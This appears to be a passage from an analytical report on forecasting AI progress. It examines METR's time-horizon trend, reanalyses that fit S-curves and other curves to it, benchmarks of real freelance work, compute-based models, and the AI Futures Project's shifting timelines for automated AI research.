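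Training compute has the longest record of the three trends and a natural unit. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it grows by a factor of four to six each year, which would multiply it by 64 to 216 over three years. At those rates, a training run 100 times as large as today's would be about 2.6 to 3.3 years away.

Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability increases with compute. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data. On average, each doubling of compute added about 0.12 units of capability. If compute grows four to six times a year, it would add 0.23 to 0.30 units, or about half of the yearly rise in the index, and better methods would account for the rest. The estimate is rough because results differed between the three generations, with compute's share ranging from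 under a third to about two thirds.

### The case for extrapolation

People can extend these lines without believing that the measurements are exact. If every human time in METR's data were too long by the same factor, each model's horizon would be too long by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, this would shift the whole line up without changing its slope, which gives the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the recorded human times affect the trend, allowing for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in times based on only a few people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger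 people. The recorded times would then be too short only for those tasks, and the slope would be wrong as well.

Forecast dates are more sensitive to error than the slope is. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast date by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months, and four months if it is 3.6 months. That is a modest error for a milestone several years away. The choice of tasks affected the trend more, as the January revision showed, but the new tasks left its direction unchanged and made progress look faster.

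Agreement between measures is another reason to trust the trend. METR times people on practical tasks, while Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, many of them collections of questions. Both find steady growth that has been faster since 2024, and their rates are close after converting between the two measures. METR has also found exponential trends outside software, though from very different starting levels. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons for these tasks grow at the same rate as in software, they lag by three to four years at a doubling time of seven months, or by about two years or less at 3.6 months.

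As a further check, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete, without help, research tasks from the company's ordinary work. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on tasks half as long. If the tasks in the two months were comparable, this shows without curve fitting that the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

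These measures are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and all lean towards coding, mathematics and other work with checkable answers, which developers have deliberately trained their models to do. Their agreement is good evidence that the growth is not an accident of one test, but much weaker evidence about growth in work that none of them covers.

Defenders can also point out that predictions of a halt before METR explained its choice of curve were wrong, since METR had seen no sign of slowing by then. The largest errors have come from forecasting too little growth. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led METR's chart with a horizon of about one hour. Fourteen months later, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours. A simple test of each method is to compare that result with what the method would have predicted in March 2025.

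| Assumption in March 2025 | Forecast horizon for May 2026 | Forecast date for 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 1 hour | Never |
| Doubling every 7 months | 4 hours | July 2027 |
| Doubling every 4 months | about 11 hours | July 2026 |

The seven-month doubling time, the cautious choice because it used the whole record, would have predicted the 16-hour measurement 14 months too late. The four-month doubling time, from the recent trend in which Kwa and colleagues had little confidence, would have been only two months late. The exact errors mean little, because the 16-hour measurement is noisy and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. It is clearer that the four-month rate did better than the seven-month rate, and that both did better than assuming progress would stop. The choice of rate moved the predicted date by a year.

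The last argument is that any forecast of when agents will manage a month of work assumes a rate of progress, even if the forecaster rejects the trend and never states the assumption. Starting from the measured rate makes the assumption explicit, and anyone who knows a reason for progress to speed up or slow down can then adjust it.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes making a forecast by extending the trend when Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, was still the leading model. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the researcher raised the central estimate to 24 hours because recent progress had perhaps been faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February 2026, and the researcher soon concluded that 24 hours was too low.

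## What reanalysis of the trend data shows

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania used METR's own measurements to argue that the growth of time horizons might already be levelling off.

### An S-curve past its turning point

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 50 percent horizons of the 15 models that had set records on METR's original tasks, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The best fit put the turning point on 6 June 2025, when the number of hours the horizon gains each month stops rising and starts to fall.

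An S-curve reaches half of its ceiling at its turning point, so the ceiling is twice the horizon in early June 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) recorded METR's original estimates of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve typically misses a measurement by only about five minutes, so it should pass through roughly 1 hour 43 minutes in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

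METR had already measured a horizon longer than the 3.4-hour ceiling before the paper appeared. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes 3.4 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, above the ceiling. Part of the difference comes from METR's revised tasks, on which o3 and GPT-5 also scored higher. With the revised scores, the same calculation gives a ceiling of between five and six hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached about three times that in May 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

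The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to horizons in minutes or hours, while METR fits the logarithms of horizons. If the curve gave GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of two seconds, it would be off by a factor of 150, but this would add no more to the squared error than missing GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by five minutes. The latest few models therefore determine almost the whole curve. From o1-preview in September 2024 onwards, their horizons rose in nearly a straight line when plotted in hours, so the middle of an S-curve, which is also nearly straight, can fit them.

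On this measure the S-curve had a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because METR chose its curve to minimise errors in the logarithm. The S-curve also has one more adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues had too few AI models to hold any back for a test. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and present their own curve as a competing hypothesis.

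### A product of S-curves

Their second argument explains how a plateau could follow a long exponential record. Suppose that AI capability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve, with turning points a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, k is the number of technologies and σ is the S-shaped function from the capability index. Each factor grows like e^x well before its turning point, so the product of all k initially grows like e^(kx). Once a technology has flattened, its factor stays close to 1, so when j of them have flattened, the product grows at a rate of about k − j. Ge and colleagues prove that the product keeps growing in this way until the last turning point, after which it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

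The slope on a logarithmic chart should become gentler each time a technology flattens, although someone who saw only part of the record could easily mistake it for a single exponential. With five technologies, the doubling time is five times as long after the fourth flattens as it was at the start. METR's chart has become steeper since 2024, so this simple version of the model does not match it.

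Ge and colleagues fitted a more flexible version to the data. It has two components, the base model and its trained ability to reason, and reasoning can improve faster than the base model did. They estimated a turning point of 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Their projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

That prediction can now be checked too. If base models had nearly stopped improving by June 2026, the horizon could only about double after the second turning point. Extending GPT-5's horizon at one doubling every seven months gives about 6 hours in June 2026, so the ceiling would be around 12 hours. A working week is more than three times that ceiling, and Kinniment and colleagues found no slowdown in November.

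The general hypothesis could still hold, because a new breakthrough would start another S-curve. Ge and colleagues point out that anyone who extends METR's line is in effect predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming. Supporters of extrapolation can accept this and reply that past breakthroughs came often enough to produce the line. Neither side can date the next breakthrough from the time horizons alone, and predicting when growth will stop requires knowing which technology will be the last.

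### Four curves with the same past

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested several shapes for the trend. Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together in a single statistical model, rather than fitting a line to horizons estimated beforehand. This Bayesian model gives a range of plausible values for every unknown, and its structure comes from educational testing. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends on its length plus a random amount specific to that task. Ability follows a chosen curve over time.

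Moss fitted four curves to METR's revised data, which runs up to GPT-5.2: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve. All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average forecast date for each curve, with 95 percent intervals. Some forecasters use the second milestone, 125 years of human work, for an AI that could automate coding altogether.

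| Curve | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

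Without the S-curve, the average dates differ by up to ten months for the first milestone and up to 31 months for the second. The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the model treats the human times as exact.

A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and guessed that the early models would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and they again scored about the same. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

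More recent measurements help separate the curves. A working month is about two doublings from a working week, or a little over seven months at METR's latest rate. That puts the first milestone in mid-2027, which is earlier than all three average dates and well before the straight line's interval begins, but inside the intervals of the two accelerating curves. However, METR changed its tasks again for the November update, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from that change.

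Forecasts of distant dates depend heavily on how strongly growth accelerates. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method gives an example from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. Changing one setting, which controls how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the model's predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

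### Unequal steps on the time scale

All of these curves also rely on METR's assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In an October 2026 reanalysis of METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that this assumption fails for short tasks. They replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend at any point to fit the results.

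The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI model, a typical half-hour task was barely harder than a two-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

When Fithian and Nguyen held back groups of tasks and predicted the results, the flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

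They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their model also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart appears to track a real and steadily rising ability, even though its labels in minutes are misleading for part of the range.

The finding matters more for forecasts, because METR's older tasks stop at about 30 hours and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. Suppose there were another flat stretch, with difficulty staying the same for tasks from one working week to fifteen. That range covers 3.9 doublings, as does the range from 2 to 30 minutes. Models might cross it after a small gain in ability, passing the working-month milestone on the way, instead of taking 14 months at METR's latest rate or 27 at its original one. If difficulty rose steeply instead, models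 would reach that milestone later, even without a slowdown in AI research.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, makes a broader version of this objection. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but measuring how fast AI is progressing, or whether it is accelerating, requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal progress. The objection applies less to a forecast date for a stated horizon, since a model either reaches 167 hours or does not. But a forecaster who gets that date by extending a line still assumes that the line will stay straight on that scale.

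### What METR's modelling choices change

In March 2026 METR published a check of how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a mistake that made the fitted success curves too shallow, which inflated the 50 percent horizons of recent models. The correction lowered some of those horizons by as much as 20 percent.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the method of analysis because the model was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Its 50 percent horizon was 12 hours in the standard analysis. METR then recalculated it as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results but lowered its horizon to 9 hours, because the few failures on easy tasks had flattened the logistic curve and made it cross 50 percent at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent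 horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent.

Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of these tasks involve. For most other models, the estimate changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent.

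The human times are also noisy. METR found that 80 percent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate horizons without this noise, METR simulated adding more of it and extrapolated back to zero. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours 40 minutes with all the tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private ones, though METR warns against relying on such figures.

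These corrections hardly affect the estimates for older models, so they change the trend's slope as well as its level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. If Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, the horizon doubled about every 3.3 months and at that rate would reach one working month after another 13 months. If it reached only 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time was 5 months and a one-month horizon was 25 months away. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but correcting the latest estimate can nearly double the projected time to a one-month horizon.

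METR still considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, and the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 already reflects that uncertainty. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to roughly 8 or 20 hours.

Estimates at 80 percent success are even less settled. Moss calculated that METR's figures were about ten times too high, with a horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet where METR had reported 15. Moss reasoned that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and that the hard ones reduce average success more than the easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model but got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.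 Under Moss's method, the projected date for models to do a month-long task with 80 percent reliability becomes 11 to 20 months later, depending on the curve.

### Tidy tasks and few human timings

Even a precise horizon would be of little use if the tasks did not resemble the work people care about. This is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures what people take it to measure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

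METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents. A single mistake rarely has severe consequences, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues themselves listed these differences from real-world work and scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model in their original study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

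Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human completion times. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study had 286 successful timings for 97 of its tasks, or about three per task. METR also paid by the hour, which Witkin says gave people a reason to work slowly. That bias is partly offset because the same people could earn bonuses for finishing quickly and because METR left failed attempts out of its averages, which makes tasks look shorter.

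Any constant bias that remains would leave the doubling time unchanged. METR argues that even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the long-run trend, because its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The argument is weaker for the recent trend. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

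Longer tasks will make this problem worse. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. A commenter on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* adds that most tasks of more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. A test made up only of self-contained tasks would become less representative as the tasks got longer.

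In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus responds to the 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, objecting that 50 percent success is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that few things that double keep doubling. Marcus adds that some of the recent gains probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, and that these help most where a program can verify the answer.

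METR agrees that some work needs a success rate of 98 percent or more before it is worth automating, but it cannot say how fast horizons at that level are growing. It estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. METR expects the trend at such high success rates to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, but this is an extrapolation.

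### The Remote Labor Index

Marcus also predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would score below 20 percent, and perhaps below 10, on the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed with Scale Labs. The index addresses several objections to METR's tasks. It consists of 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

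When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, even though GPT-5 already had a horizon of more than two hours on METR's tasks. Witkin and Marcus were therefore right that a long horizon on tidy software problems did not mean that AI could do most paid work of similar length.

The score then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.17 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, whose score came within eight months of the launch. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some of the increase came from scaffolding, because the Center for AI Safety tested newer models with stronger scaffolds.

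Marcus's range was reasonable for the models of the time, but six months later the best score was more than double its upper end. Simple extrapolation would also have missed the level by a wide margin, though it would have got the direction right. Extending a straight line through the first score and that of Claude Opus 4.6, about four months later, would have predicted roughly 8 percent for November 2026. Assuming constant percentage growth would have predicted about 13 percent.

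The index's recent growth also cannot continue for long. A score of 41.3 percent can double only once before it passes 100, so the index has to flatten however fast the models improve. The index also shares a limitation with METR's tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

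Results on messier work support that caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon at only about 16 minutes for research tasks inside OpenAI.

The objections about tidy tasks therefore apply more to how capable the models are than to whether they are improving. They matter for predicting dates because a forecaster has to know how far performance on real work lags behind the benchmark, and whether the lag is shrinking. The Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but converting that growth into hours of human work would require a separate study of how long its projects take and which of them the models complete.

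### Systems with both compute and capability data

A forecaster who wants to connect the capability trend to its causes also has little public data to work with. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to build a forecast from the public record and became an audit of that record. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, and only seven of them have both an estimate of training compute and a 50 percent horizon from METR.

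The gaps differ between open and closed systems. All 35 systems with downloadable weights have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon in Costa's data. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19, including all those from 2026, lack a compute estimate. METR did measure some open models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Costa probably missed these because the audit uses only results from the revised tasks.

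Seven systems are enough to fit a line between compute and horizon, but too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of training methods and data, which improved over the same years. The missing compute values are also not random, because whether the public can estimate a system's compute depends on its developer and release date.

Costa also measured the effect of METR's change of tasks. Across seven systems tested on both versions, one doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. This difference alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, close to the 131 days that METR reported after the revision. Most of the apparent speed-up could therefore come from the new tasks. Costa estimates that researchers would need about 31 systems tested on both versions to detect a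 change of scale as small as 10 percent.

METR's time horizon programme produced 73 percent of the quantitative results in the audit. Each new model adds a point to METR's chart, but every point depends on the same tasks and the same human timings, so an error in either can affect them all. Costa concludes that dated forecasts are still possible if they specify the test version and procedure. A forecast of a 167-hour horizon by a certain month is incomplete without that information, because the same model could reach 167 hours on one version of METR's tasks but not on another.

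## Models that derive the pace from its causes

Time horizons and the compute used to build AI models have both grown steadily since 2019. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how much more slowly time horizons would grow if compute growth slowed.

### Compute as the only limit

Their model makes the time horizon depend on training compute and on the quality of training methods:

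Y = F(A × C)

Y is METR's 50 percent horizon, C is training compute, and A measures algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that achieve the same ability with less compute. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so forecasters combine them into one quantity, A × C, called effective compute.

Better methods come from experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas rather than to train the finished model. The exponent λ determines how much faster methods improve when E grows, and β how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate holds steady only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

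growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Compute is growing so fast that any departure from this rate halves within months.

Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

If a company keeps dividing its compute in the same proportions between experiments and training, C and E grow at the same rate as its total research compute. The equations then combine into

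growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

They checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families accounted for 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after a correction for the balance between model size and training data. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by about 37 percent. The evidence is thin, because most of the horizons were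 inferred from other benchmarks and the largest models fell slightly below the line.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the trend alone implies. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years.

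The delay is longer at 80 percent success because those horizons are shorter today, so more of the remaining doublings fall after 2028, when each one takes longer. More distant milestones are delayed more for the same reason. If the slight bend at the top of the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow further, and a one-week horizon at 50 percent success comes seven years late instead of two.

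Leading agents reached a horizon of one working week in November 2026. Extending GPT-5's horizon at one doubling every seven months would have put this between autumn 2027 and early 2028, even with no slowdown in compute. The forecast was therefore too slow before the projected slowdown had begun. This does not test the effect of a slowdown, but it weakens the argument for a constant γ, which relied on horizons growing at a constant rate.

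### What changes if AI does the research

The equation for A has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute for experiments limits progress, and that adding people, or AI agents doing their work, would not speed it up. This assumption makes horizon growth exactly proportional to compute growth.

In an appendix, they relax this assumption by letting research depend on both experimental compute and labour. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff was growing 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving the growth of compute would slow horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. Including labour barely changes the result because the number of human researchers grows slowly compared with compute.

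AI labour could grow much faster than human labour. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, then with the appendix's values, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep horizons growing at the old rate. No company can hire that fast, but it might reach that rate by running more and better agents. However, agents also run on chips, and the calculation assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments.

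If AI labour does matter, better models can do more research, which produces even better models. Researchers call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips and no new human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume this does not happen and say that their model stops being accurate if it begins.

### The AI Futures Project's feedback loop

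The AI Futures Project centres its forecasts on this feedback. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a leading American company automates its own research and has a superhuman AI researcher by September 2027.

The group replaced the model behind that scenario in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new version, which follows a single leading company. As its AI improves, agents write more of the code for experiments, so the company can set up experiments faster. The AI also gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. More productive experiments lead to better training methods, which raise effective compute and so produce a more capable AI.

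The loop slows because ideas get harder to find, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, and because the company has limited compute for experiments, however quickly its agents write the code. The model therefore treats coding and taste separately. Once coding takes almost no time, automating more of it adds little, but better taste still gets more out of each experiment.

The model's main milestones follow the same order:

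- An automated coder could replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher also has the research taste of the best human researcher, which makes all the human researchers obsolete.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

After the second milestone, the pace depends on how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes relative to the last. In the April 2025 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first took a year, five would take 33 months, and even an unlimited number would take only 40 months. In the December model's middle case, where only research taste improves, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, so five would take more than seven years if the first took a year.

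Most of that difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The new estimate is based on how fast AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. It remained very uncertain, and successive doublings still got faster in 38 percent of the simulations.

### A curve that reaches infinity

To predict dates from this loop, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The December version estimated this by extending METR's time horizons to a length at which its authors judged an AI could take over all coding. By default, it assumed each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, so horizons grow faster than exponentially.

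The authors defend this choice with an argument about the end point. If AI someday outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and an exponential curve never gets there. A curve with shrinking doubling times does. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, n doublings take

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 70 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

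and the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months.

The objection is that the assumed shape of such a curve largely determines the forecast. In this example, 20 doublings take 61 months and 25 take 65. An AI whose horizon is 32 times shorter would therefore reach a distant milestone less than four months later. With a constant doubling time of seven months, the delay would be almost three years. The date depends mainly on the assumed 10 percent. METR had pointed out how sensitive the group's model is to this setting, and Moss found little in the measured horizons to determine its value.

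The December model's own results show the same sensitivity. With Kokotajlo's settings, it predicted an automated coder in 2029. Switching to exponential growth moved the date to 2034, and also using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

They answered the criticism partly by letting users of the model choose a curve that grows exponentially or more slowly. Kokotajlo also did not treat the faster growth since 2024 as proof that horizons were heading for infinity. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially, and companies had been expanding reinforcement learning at an unsustainable rate. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

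In August 2026 the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It also concedes that disagreement over the curve can lead to very different forecasts.

### From 2027 to 2031 and back

The group's forecasts are easy to misread because they include a scenario, model results and personal judgments for several milestones. Of these milestones, the superhuman AI researcher is the easiest to follow from beginning to end.

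| Published | Kind of forecast | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario | September 2027 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median | 2031 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Judgment of all the authors | probably during 2027 |

The first change is smaller than it looks because the April 2025 scenario was a fast case. Kokotajlo's most likely year for the start of an intelligence explosion was 2027, but the median was 2028.

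The December 2025 revision pushed back the forecast for a related milestone, the superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that does a company's coding work at 30 times the speed of its best engineer. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, a forecaster in the group, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The group attributed about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of software research, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI systems. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and treating experimental compute as a separate input added about another.

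Revised settings, mostly for time horizons, added the last of the five years to the forecast, and only about seven months of that year came from slower growth in measured horizons at 80 percent success. The date moved mainly because the authors had changed their minds about how AI research works. Lifland's personal forecast moved less, from 2030 for a superhuman coder to mid-2032 for an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, because Lifland had never fully trusted the old model.

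By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Kokotajlo had written in December that an earlier date would be justified if benchmark trends kept their pace. METR published its faster doubling time and its result for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the original model, remarked that the project's forecasters had moved towards FutureSearch's more cautious dates during 2025 and then quickly moved back.

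The August update changed the method more than the dates. Its preferred starting point was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, the uplift in excess of 1 doubles at a constant rate, so the time until an automated coder arrives is

t = d × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's central estimates were 2, 20 and five months. They give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so a date of about May 2028.

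Companies can in principle measure today's uplift, unlike the horizon needed for an automated coder, but estimates differ widely. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as a rough lower bound. Putting those values into the formula moves the date to September 2027 or April 2030.

The same update compared events with the original scenario and found that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of that speed, or in early 2028 at 60 percent, which Kokotajlo also considered.

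### The return to 2027

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. The largest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level reached five months later in the AI 2027 scenario.

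This had been unlikely under their model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the probability of a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than 4 percent.

The forecasters kept the model and discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because that implied slower growth than in most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November. Several simpler extrapolations, including the trend in AI's research taste and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

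Filtering works well if the model is right and events have followed one of its less likely paths. But a result this unlikely under the model may instead mean that the model is wrong, in which case the surviving simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. A search for flaws in the model was inconclusive. The simpler methods offer some protection, but several also use Anthropic's figures, so any errors in those figures could affect them too.

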